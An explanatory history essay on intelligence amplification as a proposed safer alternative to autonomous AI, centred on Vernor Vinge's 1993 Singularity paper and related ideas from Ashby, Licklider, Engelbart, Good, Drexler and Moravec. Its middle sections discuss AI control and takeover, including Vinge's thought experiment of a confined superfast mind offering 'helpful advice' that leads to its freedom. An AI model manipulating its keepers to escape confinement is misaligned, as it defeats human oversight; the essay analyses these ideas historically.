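# Intelligence amplification as a proposed safer route than autonomous AI in the early 1990s

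## What intelligence amplification meant before 1993

Intelligence amplification (IA) means using tools, networks, brain interfaces or biology to raise what people can do intellectually while they remain part of the thinking system. People usually contrast it with autonomous AI, a machine that thinks without a human in the process. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, the American mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that either one could lead to greater-than-human intelligence, and hoped that IA would be the safer of the two. By the Singularity he meant the point at which such intelligence drives events and older models of the future fail. The idea of amplifying intelligence was nearly forty years old by then, and the people who developed it had wanted it for other reasons.

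### Four things under one name

Better tools are the oldest kind of IA. A slide rule or card index does part of the mental work without changing the mind. Close coupling between a person and a computer goes further, because they exchange partial results so quickly that each one's next step depends on the other's last. Networking people amplifies the intelligence of the group, without any member having to become cleverer. The last kind changes the brain itself, through drugs, genes or surgery. The boundaries between these kinds are loose. For example, an implant counts as close coupling if it only carries signals faster, but as a change to the brain if it alters how the brain works.

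People used the label at least this widely at the time. *Intelligence augmentation*, an online reading list from about 1994, put Montessori schooling, machines, genetic tampering and drugs (which "don't seem to work (yet)") under one heading. This grouping is unhelpful for thinking about safety, because someone with a better card index wants the same things as before, and it is much less obvious that someone with a redesigned brain would.

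Three cases show the limits of this broad definition. The first is a person with a calculator. She chooses the sum, reads the result and decides what it is for. The calculator does all the arithmetic, but that is a small part of her problem, so the case counts as a weak form of IA. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) used an existing phrase, "mechanically extended man", for arrangements like this, in which the human supplies the initiative, the direction and the criterion of success, and everything else is there to help.

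Vinge's 1993 example of intelligence amplification was a person with a PhD using a good workstation. Together, he wrote, they could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. Either alone would have scored lower, at least with the software of that time.

A system in which a person only approves a machine's answers is hard to classify as either intelligence amplification or autonomous AI. Licklider suggested the name "humanly extended machines" for systems whose designers had aimed at full automation and fallen short, so that the operators mostly did whatever proved infeasible to automate. He did not count these systems as symbiotic. But people also judge the machine's contributions in the partnership he wanted, so the difference must be whether their judgement changes the output. An approver who sets the standard and sends bad answers back does some of the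 thinking, but if the approver signs everything, the system is in practice autonomous AI. One can check by removing the person and seeing whether the answers get worse. The difference is a matter of degree, and as the machine improves, the system may become autonomous in practice without anyone having decided it, even if the same person stays in the same job.

### Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart

W. Ross Ashby was a British psychiatrist who worked on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1956 he proposed an intelligence amplifier, and he was careful to note that an amplifier cannot create its output from nothing. A crane driver can lift a heavy load by moving a lever because coal or oil supplies the power, while the driver's own effort only works the controls.

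Ashby thought the same method would work for problem solving, because he took problem solving to be largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of selecting the right number, path or word from all the possible ones. A person can make only so many selections directly, but can use them to choose or build a device that makes many more. Ashby's example was a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between raising and lowering, which is one bit, so a year of corrections comes to 36,500 bits. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, the owner has amplified that selection about 36 times. Ashby reasoned that if intelligence is the power to select well, it too can be amplified.

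TIME magazine's report *Science: Intelligence Amplifier* compared the proposed machine to the engine of a bulldozer, which amplifies the driver's muscle power. It also quoted Ashby's remark that a random sequence, if long enough, contains all the answers. The difficulty is then sifting them, and Ashby argued that this can be quick. Examining a million atoms a second to find one particular atom in the visible universe would take hopelessly long. If the searcher can instead ask which half the atom is in, then which half of that half, at one question a second, the search takes about four minutes. But someone must be able to sort the possibilities into halves and recognise the half that holds the answer, which is the difficult part of most interesting problems.

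The bulldozer comparison also overstates the human's role. A thermostat makes all 36,500 corrections without its owner, whose only part was choosing the device. Under the definition used here, Ashby's amplifier is closer to autonomous AI than to IA, and he did not regard this as a drawback. In one of the founding statements of intelligence amplification, he pointed out that a regulator built by another regulator can exceed its maker's capacity. He presented this as a benefit and wondered whether people might build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society.

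Licklider, an American psychologist, started from a record he kept in the spring and summer of 1957 of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once he had plotted them. When he had to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against noise, no two of the experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours making the figures comparable and a few seconds reading off the answer. He also noticed that he chose what to attempt largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. Licklider said that the sampling was inadequate, but the record did not need to be representative to illustrate that a good deal of skilled mental work is clerical.

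Licklider proposed coupling people and computers closely enough to work together on a problem while it was still taking shape. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, run them against data, draw graphs and do the other routine work between decisions. Existing computers could not work this way because they needed a fully formulated problem in advance. Licklider gave the example of a general who formulates his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and receives twenty feet of printed numbers the following week, long after the battle has ended.

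"Man-Computer Symbiosis" describes symbiosis as a stage before autonomous AI, though later readers sometimes treat it as an alternative. Licklider wrote that symbiosis was "probably not the ultimate paradigm" for complex systems, and he conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Before then, he expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. That left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". By his own account, he made the concession partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, but he expressed the same outlook later in the paper, writing that men will set the goals "at least in the early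 years".

Licklider looked forward to the interim in which people and computers would work together because he expected it to be the most creative and exciting period in human history. He did not present it as a protection. His closest point to one about safety was that people would handle very improbable situations, for which the machine has no routine. That argument is about reliability, and it does not require amplifying the person held in reserve for emergencies.

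Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, gave the idea its fullest theory in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962). His aim, as he put it in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), was to increase a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He held that people always rely on language, physical artifacts, methods and training to tackle such problems. These aids break a large problem into steps small enough for a human mind to take. He therefore thought the unit to improve was the whole system of a trained person and these aids.

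An improvement low in the system can also improve the levels above it. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a stylus that copies any line of printed text the writer passes it over. Once rearranging a draft takes almost no effort, the writer can put thoughts down in any order, sort them afterwards, and pursue a more tangled line of thought than before. To see the effect in reverse, he and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slower and less precise, and it tired the arm. Engelbart then supposed that a civilisation with only brick-sized pencils would have kept different records, developed different institutions and done less careful reasoning on paper. The experiment shows that clumsy tools slow writing down, but these wider effects are conjecture, though not absurd.

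Engelbart knew Ashby's term and at first rejected it because he was not trying to make people more intelligent. He came to accept it on the condition that it implied no attempt to raise native human intelligence. He wrote that the amplified intelligence belongs to the system as a whole. On this view, a workstation leaves a scientist as intelligent as she was, but the two together are more intelligent than she is alone. Engelbart allowed that some research might admit "the use of special drugs", but his own programme did not involve altering the brain. He also noted that the system's thinking is subject to human motivation, purpose and will. That remark could have supported an argument about uncontrolled machines, but Engelbart made it as part of his description of how the system works.

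### The intelligence explosion

The worry rested on the premise that a clever enough machine would design cleverer ones, which these three had not made central. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century. He said it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that the machine was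 "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is awkward because the machine must already be under some control before its advice on the subject is worth having. Good nevertheless favoured building one, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early. Vinge, who quoted the passage about docility in 1993, thought that Good had seen the runaway clearly but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences.

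By 1990 nothing resembling Good's machine existed. Commercial hopes in the 1980s had rested on expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, but many of them disappointed their buyers because they were expensive to update and failed on cases the rules didn't cover. Meanwhile, powerful workstations were spreading among engineers and scientists, and Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, let their users answer one another's questions within hours. A person with a computer and a network connection was gaining ability from year to year more clearly than the computer alone was.

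### Vinge before the 1993 essay

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and had been writing about amplified minds since the 1960s. His 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!" follows a chimpanzee who gets its intelligence from a link to a computer and escapes from the people running the experiment. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he listed the story under IA, as an example of human-computer interface research taken to its extreme.

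Vinge recalled in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction under *Singularity*, that he first used the term later, on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote a column of about 900 words for the magazine *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The column predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. He presented this partly as a professional problem for novelists, who needed a nuclear war to slow things down if they wanted to set a story more than a century ahead in an intelligible world.

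His explanation of why the future would become unknowable is harder to reconcile with IA. In 2001 he recalled reasoning that once a human-equivalent intelligence existed, the creative impetus would no longer come from us. This applies well enough to a machine, but less clearly to amplified people, because the impetus would in a sense still be ours. Much of the later dispute is about whether that sense is strong enough to matter.

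In Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, a few survivors who spent the Singularity in suspended time emerge to find the Earth empty of human life. Hal Finney (1998), who had first encountered Vinge's idea in this novel, argued in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Singularity* that advanced AI did not appear to be the cause. He relied on the account of the character who had lived closest to the event, which suggested that technology had given people powers much like telepathy and that humanity was merging into a single group mind. This is one reader's inference from one character's account. If Finney was right, Vinge had imagined a Singularity brought about by linked human minds several years before he recommended anything of the kind, though in the novel no participants remained on Earth to describe the outcome.

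## Vinge's 1993 argument and the projects it proposed

Vinge's audience in 1993 was mostly aerospace engineers. NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland and the Ohio Aerospace Institute had brought them to a hotel in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March to discuss the sciences that space exploration might need over the next thousand years. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), contain his paper, notes on the workshops and the transcript of a panel with the four main speakers. The other three were Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Carol Stoker, who was testing remotely operated vehicles at NASA for Mars exploration; and Myron Krueger, one of the founders of virtual reality.

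In roughly the first half of the paper, before discussing IA, Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence was coming and that nobody could ban it, confine it or make it safe with rules. He turned to IA after rejecting those protections, so a reader who thinks one of them would work has less reason to want IA.

### The prediction

Vinge described four routes to greater-than-human intelligence. Computers could become "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network, together with its users, could do the same. People could become so closely linked to computers that it would be reasonable to call them superhumanly intelligent. Biologists could find ways to improve the brain. The first route is autonomous AI, but the other three include people as part of the intelligence, so the event he was predicting might come from amplified humans.

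Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence. This reason is weaker than it looks, because he thought the first three all depended on computer hardware continuing to improve. In his 2003 notes, included in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of the essay, Vinge (2013) added that the fourth depends on hardware too, though indirectly. A stall in hardware would therefore have delayed all four.

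Vinge inferred from the hardware trend that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought the range reasonable, and about four years of it remain.

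Vinge explained why progress would then speed up by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die with it. People can imagine the result first and drop a bad idea, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected superhuman minds to run such simulations much faster still, and to use them to make even more intelligent minds. He didn't estimate the gain at each step. The analogy makes a large acceleration plausible, but it doesn't show that the change would come "in the blink of an eye", as he thought it might.

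Vinge also considered that none of this might happen. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued, on different grounds, that running a program is not enough to produce a mind. Hardware might also fall short. At a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants thought that computers were ten to forty years away from the raw power of the brain. One minority thought the largest machines of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If that second minority was right, or if Penrose or Searle was, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would fail to automate the increasingly complex work of hardware design. Penrose's and Searle's objections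 weaken the case for IA less than he allowed, since an amplified person already has a mind.

In his 2003 notes, Vinge wrote that he had missed the strongest objection, that engineers might get the hardware and still be unable to organise it. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under this law, each thousandfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to what software can do.

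Geoffrey Landis, who moderated the panel, asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself. Vinge replied that "design" might be too strong a word. He said that people building the largest computer systems were already using tools to generate partial solutions and then choosing among them, partly by gut feeling. Nobody would understand the final product, he said, but parents do not fully understand their children either. This answer resolves the apparent paradox, but it also means that the makers would not understand what they had made, which would make it harder to control.

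### Bans, confinement and rules

Vinge argued against a ban on the grounds that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. Forbidding such advances therefore "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought this would hold even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. At the panel, Stoker asked whether people really wanted to build machines that would put them out of business within fifty years. Krueger answered that the work had momentum, and that there was a competition to reach the place she did not want to go. Stoker interrupted as he began to describe what would happen to those who did not get there first.

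The only bans Vinge mentioned were fictional, such as the one in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* on machines made in the likeness of a human mind. His argument is convincing when one country passes a law alone or when nobody can check compliance. He did not discuss an agreement whose parties could verify each other's compliance. Such an agreement would change the incentives he relied on.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler, known for his writing on nanotechnology, accepted that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened the human position. But he argued, in Vinge's summary, that people could confine them with rules or physical barriers, examine their results and use what was safe. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

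Drexler had a similar plan for molecular machinery. Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* explains his idea, outlined in the same book, of a sealed assembler lab for building things at the molecular scale. A single cubic micron has room for millions of components, so a few cubic microns are a large working space. A wall one centimetre thick around a device one micron across is like a wall kilometres thick around a person, and a small electric spark can incinerate the device. A researcher could therefore try almost anything inside without asking a committee's permission.

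Vinge thought that confining a mind was "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house with only limited data access to the masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that within some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

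Vinge's objection is that a confined machine could still influence people through its advice, which Drexler's physical wall would not stop. People who want to use the machine's results have to let them out, and a mind, unlike a molecular device in a sealed lab, can choose its results for their effect on the people who read them. Still, the thought experiment proves less than Vinge took from it. The confined mind thinks fast but learns about its keepers at their speed, perhaps a few sentences for each year of thought, and they can take as long as they like to check each piece of advice. Keepers who accept only what they can verify for themselves might be fairly safe, but they would get much less out of the machine than less careful keepers would.

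Vinge called this kind of mind, human in quality but running faster, *weak superhumanity*. He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks at that speed would be about 57,000 years of thought. *Strong superhumanity* would be a mind of a higher kind. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would ever arrive at a human insight in a thousand years of experience. If not, the house example understates the problem, because its prisoner is only a fast human. He believed strong superhumanity was the better guide to what would follow the Singularity.

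Another way to make the machine safe is to build rules into its mind, as Isaac Asimov did with his fictional robots. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave the machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous model. He did not estimate how much the rules would reduce the machine's ability, though his argument depends on it. People buy many products that safety rules have made slower or more expensive, usually because the same rules bind every seller. Vinge had already rejected the possibility of binding everyone to the same rules when he rejected the ban.

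All three protections therefore fail for much the same reason. A country that obeys a ban falls behind one that does not, and a company falls behind its competitors if it limits its machine's abilities or takes a month to check each answer. Vinge's argument depends on rivals being unable to hold one another to such limits. His conclusion is hard to avoid under that assumption, but without it most of the first half of the essay would need rewriting.

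Vinge thought failure could be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, though perhaps not the scariest. The new world would still have uses for minds of about human ability, such as running automatic devices or serving as components of larger minds. Some might only process signals. Others might seem very human, except for a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993, and they might be the nearest thing to people left. Vinge recalled Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", which was to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, but admitted it was hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it.

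### Setting the initial conditions

Vinge argued that people could not prevent the Singularity but would still be the ones to start it, and were free to set initial conditions that made events less hostile than they might otherwise be. He compared this to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and conceded that the right nudge may not be clear. That concession leads directly into his section on intelligence amplification.

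The colon is the closest the first half of the essay comes to saying that IA is safer. Vinge implied through the order of his argument that IA might be the right nudge, but he did not write there that amplified people would be kinder than machines or easier to control. When he introduced the subject, he described network and interface research as "something as profound (and potential wild)" as AI, which is an unlikely way to recommend a precaution.

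In 2003 he added that planning might make a difference only in a *soft takeoff*, a transition to superhuman control that takes decades or perhaps more than a century. In a *hard takeoff* the transition takes a few hundred hours, which he thought would be very hard to plan for. The worst version he could imagine was an arms race between two countries, in which the equivalent of decades of espionage would happen in the last few hours.

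The competition that defeats a ban also threatens IA, because rivals have reason to remove the person from the loop if the machine does better alone. Landis suggested at the panel that computers might serve best as enhancers of intelligence, with people and machines each doing what the other does badly. Krueger said that this might be "an intermediate stage", and Moravec agreed. Vinge's essay contains a partial answer, because he thought IA was very likely a much easier road to superhumanity than AI, in which case competition would push people towards it. His hope for a safer route therefore depended on IA also being quicker, at least for long enough to matter.

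### The projects

Vinge defined IA broadly, writing that whenever people become better able to find information or pass it on, they have in some sense gone beyond natural intelligence. Most of the engineers doing this work did not think of it as IA. Vinge wanted them to, because they might then choose projects that ordinary work on interfaces and networks would not have led them to. He did not want AI research to lose attention or money. He expected each field to keep finding uses for the other's results, which makes it difficult to advance IA alone.

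Stoker was already choosing people over automation, for engineering reasons. She had used an underwater vehicle in Antarctica whose camera turned when the operator's head turned, and she hoped to explore Mars with similar equipment. In her paper for NASA, she called this an alternative to artificial intelligence because the operator supplies the intelligence and the software can be much simpler. Her argument holds only as long as the software is the harder part to obtain.

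Vinge's first project was to bring people into problems that programmers usually leave to the machine. His example was hill-climbing, in which a program looks for the best combination of settings by changing them slightly and keeping each change that improves the result. The program can get stuck on a combination that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. When there are only two settings, a programmer can plot the results as a map and a person can see the highest point at a glance, but no such map exists for fifty settings. Vinge proposed displays and controls that would give people some feel for these larger problems, so that their intuition could direct the search while the computer carried out the steps.

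Vinge proposed a similar partnership in art. Programmers had written many labour-saving tools for artists, but he wanted a "greater merging of competence", and he praised the work of the computer artist Karl Sims. As Krueger described it at the panel, Sims's program generates visual patterns, a person picks the appealing ones, and the program produces more from those choices. The program relies entirely on the person's sense of beauty and produces a variety of patterns that no person could draw. At Vinge's workshop, the sculptor Rob Fisher offered his own example, using computer models of solid objects to make a sculpture, and Vinge agreed that it was the kind of thing he meant.

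Krueger then suggested that Sims's program could build a model of the person's judgements and select for beauty by itself, an addition he thought would be relatively easy. With a further step that rewarded originality, it might compete with an artist who invents a new way of seeing. The person would go from being a partner to supplying training examples, and then would no longer be needed. These additions would turn one of Vinge's examples of IA into autonomous AI, though nobody at the panel treated this as a change of subject.

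Vinge's chess project was partly meant to encourage research on teams of a person and a computer. Programs could already beat almost all human players in 1993, and Vinge asked how much work anyone had done on using that power to help a human play better still. He wanted at least some tournaments to admit these teams, because admitting computers had encouraged research on chess programs. When he reread Good's 1965 paper for his notes, he found that Good had also proposed such teams, along with shuffling the pieces' starting positions. Good had also speculated that a symbiosis of humans and machines might be an interim step towards the ultraintelligent machine. By 2003 the former world champion Garry Kasparov had developed matches between computer-assisted players, but as far as Vinge knew, general tournaments still did not admit them.

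Decision support systems are programs that help people such as managers choose between options. Vinge thought existing ones were too much like oracles, giving answers that users could only accept or reject. He wanted the user to guide the program as much as the program informed the user. Of his proposed projects, this one bears most directly on whether people keep control, because a person who can only accept or reject answers soon starts approving everything. Vinge proposed it as a way to improve decisions and did not mention safety.

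Vinge also wanted people to have access to computers and networks away from their desks. This adds intelligence by making the workstation's help available for more of the day. He noted that commercial motives were already driving plenty of work on this, and most people now have such access through smartphones.

Two of the projects were meant to amplify groups. One concerned *groupware*, software that helps people on a local network work together. Vinge wanted its designers to regard the group as a single "combination organism" and perhaps devise its equivalent of a meeting's rules of order. The software could keep the group on topic, give everyone the same data, and separate members' expertise from their egos. He limited the idea to teams with a common task, warning that in a political meeting the automation would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

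The other was the Internet, which Vinge expected to move fastest and which "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He thought the computer systems of 1993 would break under their own complexity without the help their administrators got from one another on Usenet, which he called a "group mind". He compared the Internet to the biologist Lynn Margulis's picture of all life on Earth as a data processor, but a million times faster and with millions of intelligent humans as its parts. In 2003 he wondered whether such a compound creature would be self-aware, or whether only intelligences within a certain range of sizes need self-awareness.

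A network of this kind can become more capable without any of its members understanding or directing the whole, so it fits the hope of human participation better than the hope of human control. At Vinge's workshop, some participants feared a division between the universities, companies and government offices that depended on networks and a public that had little access to them. Vinge and another participant replied that public access was growing and gave the Cleveland Freenet, a free local network, as an example.

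The remaining projects connect computers to living tissue. Vinge began with artificial limbs because they had a market and engineers could already build devices that pass signals between nerves and silicon. He cited a 1992 paper on an electrode array for recording from and stimulating peripheral nerves, and called such devices a step towards direct communication. Prostheses have since been developed that carry signals in both directions. *Engineering Neural Interface Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes systems that decode a person's intention from brain activity, move an artificial limb, and send touch or pressure signals back to the nervous system.

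### One hundred bits and one million bits per second

Vinge thought a slow direct link to the brain might be feasible because people learn so flexibly. Surgeons might not have to choose the target neurons precisely, since the patient could learn to use whichever ones the electrodes reached. He wrote that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims whose only alternative was a menu-driven interface. By comparison, a patient who picks one item from a 32-item menu every five seconds sends one bit per second, since each choice carries five bits.

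A link of 100 bits per second would also have more than twice the capacity needed to transmit the words of ordinary speech. Conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, and picking one word from a vocabulary of 125,000 takes about 17 bits, which gives a ceiling of roughly 45 bits per second. The true figure for the words is lower, because some words are much more common than others and the start of a sentence often makes the rest predictable. This estimate leaves out the tone and emphasis that the voice also carries.

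The best brain implants of 2025 and 2026 have not reached that rate. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with paralysis who used a speech implant at home for nearly two years, at an average of 56 words a minute. In tests with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the system decoded more than 99 per cent of his words correctly. By the same arithmetic, his average speed with that vocabulary is at most about 16 bits per second. The review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives a record of 78 words a minute with a vocabulary of only 1,024 words, or at most 13 bits per second. It also lists 62 words a minute with the larger vocabulary, or about 17 bits per second. Vinge seems to have set his threshold for usefulness too high, since the man with the implant kept a full-time job and ran his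 own computer with about a sixth of that capacity. But the implant restored a lost ability, and a healthy speaker is still nearly three times as fast.

Vinge's larger estimate was for the optic nerve. He thought plugging into it could give about 1 megabit per second, some 10,000 times his figure for stroke patients and more than 20,000 times the ceiling for conversation. According to Landis, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye discards about 98 per cent of the data before the signal enters the nerve. If both rough figures are right, the eye takes in about 50 megabits per second and sends on one. To imitate that signal, an engineer would have to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision.

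The gain would be smaller than it appears from the figure, because anyone looking at a screen already uses the optic nerve, and electrodes that replaced the eye's signal would not increase the nerve's capacity. The stroke patient's link also runs the other way, from brain to machine, the direction in which people are slowest. Vinge recognised part of this, writing that a high-bandwidth connection in addition to the brain's existing paths would be much harder to achieve, and that pushing a grid of receivers into an adult brain "certainly won't do it".

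His solution was to have the grid in place while the brain was forming, so that the brain would develop around it. He proposed trying this on animal embryos by giving their developing brains access to complex simulated neural structures. He expected no amplification in the first years, only results of interest to people who study how brains grow. In the long run, the experiments might produce animals with extra senses and "interesting intellectual abilities". This method, the most powerful link on the list, could not improve any living adult. If people ever applied it to humans, the amplified ones would be a new generation whose minds had never worked without the machine.

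### The withdrawal

After describing the embryo experiments, Vinge assessed the proposals as a whole. He had hoped that the discussion of IA would yield some "clearly safer approaches to the Singularity", since IA lets people take part in the transcendence. Looking back, he was sure of little more than that people should consider the proposals and that they might provide more options. He found some of them a little scary on their face.

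Vinge's reasons were that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite", as one of his informal reviewers had pointed out, and that humans have evolved a habit of deadly competition, which a newly built mind might lack. Even an Internet that woke up along with all of humanity could look like a nightmare. At the panel he was less hopeful about newly built minds, saying that the first successful robots would probably be ones whose creators had a motive for making them competitive.

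Readers could miss the withdrawal because of what follows it in the essay. Vinge then imagined that people could have the Singularity on whatever terms they liked, and thought they would first ask for humans to become their own successors. Injustice might then be milder, because the successors would know where they came from, and those who chose to remain unaltered could hope for kind treatment. He was describing the outcome he preferred, not claiming that IA was a safe way to reach it, and he immediately raised a difficulty with the outcome itself. A mind that lives indefinitely has to keep growing, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have with the person it used to be once it had become great enough. He thought that an era in which minds can merge and copy parts of themselves would be strange "no matter how cleverly and benignly it is brought to be". Finally, he suggested that IA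 research might help people understand what ethics could mean in such a world.

Vinge did not later restore his claim about IA's safety. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a slightly changed version of the essay for the winter issue of *Whole Earth Review*, dropped the prediction that the Internet might reach the Singularity first, the warning about groupware in politics and the sentence about the nightmare, but it kept the withdrawal of the claim. Ten years later he annotated the dates, the takeoff, the chess teams and the Internet, but not the withdrawal. Later summaries that present the essay as an endorsement of IA's safety omit this passage.

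## What others argued for between 1988 and 1995

Others besides Vinge expected people to alter themselves or join their machines. Hans Moravec, who sat on the 1993 panel with Vinge, had proposed this in 1988, and Gregory Stock, Marvin Minsky and Robin Hanson published their own versions in 1993 and 1994. None of the four recommended it as protection against autonomous AI, and Moravec concluded that altered people would be more dangerous than robots. Most wanted longer lives, more wisdom or a share in whatever the machines discovered, while Hanson was mainly working out what would follow if the technology came.

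### Moravec on joining the robots

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that intelligent machines, humanity's "artificial progeny", would take over from the human race. He based his date for this on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which he repeated in *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from the book. Each of the optic nerve's million fibres delivers about ten results a second, and a computer-vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each result, so the retina's work is equivalent to a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplied by a compromise figure of 10,000 to get ten trillion instructions a second for the whole brain.

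The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The compromise figure for the brain's computing power was a guess, but a tenfold error would move these dates by less than seven years. The larger uncertainty was whether anyone could write the software.

Moravec did not want to be left behind by machines. Long life would lose much of its point, he wrote, if people spent it "staring stupidly" at machines that had to explain their discoveries in baby talk. He rejected genetic engineering as a remedy because improved humans would still be made of protein, which tolerates only a narrow range of conditions, and their neurons would still switch less than a thousand times a second. He called such a human "a second-rate kind of robot". He thought moving the brain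 into a robot body would leave its intelligence as limited as before.

His solution was uploading, which means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the person's mind runs there. In the operation he imagined, a robot surgeon rests a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the exposed brain of a conscious patient. It measures the top few millimetres, writes a program that does what that layer does, and adjusts the program until its signals match those of the living tissue. The patient can press a button to let the program take over for a moment, and should notice no difference. The surgeon then makes the change permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer, until the skull is empty.

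In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec described proposals such as uploading as his answer to the "annoying certainty" that machines would overtake people in every area. His argument starts from the same prediction as a safety argument, but the harm he wanted to avoid was exclusion from interesting developments. Uploading would also come too late to make the arrival of capable machines safer, since one of those machines would have to exist already to perform the operation.

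Moravec expected an uploaded person to change quickly. Someone thinking a thousand times faster would be bored almost at once, so they would soon have to alter their capacity for boredom, and they would also need more memory. People would then exchange skills and memories until, in the long run, each remembered mostly other people's experiences. Moravec was content with this, although it means that someone who joined the machines to avoid missing anything would not remain the same person for very long.

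Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments about the dangers of AI, reports that Hans Moravec took the view in *Mind Children* that people may need to hurry towards AI despite the threat it poses, because it could help them survive other threats.

### Safe robots and dangerous people

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) set out a plan for the people who stayed as they were. He described four generations of robots, each lasting about a decade, with the abilities of reptiles, then mammals, then primates, and finally humans by 2040. Robots would take over the work, and companies would run without staff. Voters would tax these companies to pay everyone a pension, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth.

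Moravec thought people could keep control because they would write the machines' motives. Enslaving a human takes force and constant vigilance, he argued, but engineers can build a robot that enjoys serving. Every company would have something like Asimov's laws in its software, perhaps the whole of corporate law, and law-abiding companies would act together against any that broke the rules. Vinge had objected that competition would favour machines without such rules. Moravec's arrangement at least addresses this, because the rules and this enforcement would apply to every company on Earth. It still requires voters to keep control of systems much cleverer than themselves, and to agree on the rules across national borders.

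Altered people had no such rules built into them. Moravec wrote that a human who became an expandable robot could grow into something "seriously dangerous", and that a number of them might trample the planet by accident. He therefore proposed letting people improve their health, strength and intelligence only within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up their vote, pension, police protection and right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up a home in space.

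Vinge hoped human participation would make the transition safer, but Moravec saw human origin as the source of the danger, because nobody had designed the human's motives. His plan to banish altered humans depends on machines keeping the motives their makers give them. If they do not, the machines would be a greater danger than the humans he proposed to banish.

The banishment has its own weakness, because Moravec expected the exiles to develop faster than Earth's taxed and regulated companies, and he described space as a place where anyone who fell behind was likely to be eaten. He suggested extending the companies' police duties to planetary defence, but he did not explain how the slower side would win. He also expected former humans to stay decent because immortals who trade with one another benefit from a good reputation, but that gives them less reason to be decent to people on Earth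 who have little to offer them.

### Stock's superorganism and Minsky's heirs

In *Metaman* (1993), the biophysicist Gregory Stock argued that people and their machines already formed a single living thing. He compared machines to a shell, which is not alive but is part of the animal that made it. In his account, trade and transport kept this organism supplied, and science, government and business together served as its brain. He wrote that humans and machines "are not competing; they are collaborating", and that it was reasonable to ask whether the two would eventually merge. Implanted telephones, for example, might give people something close to telepathy.

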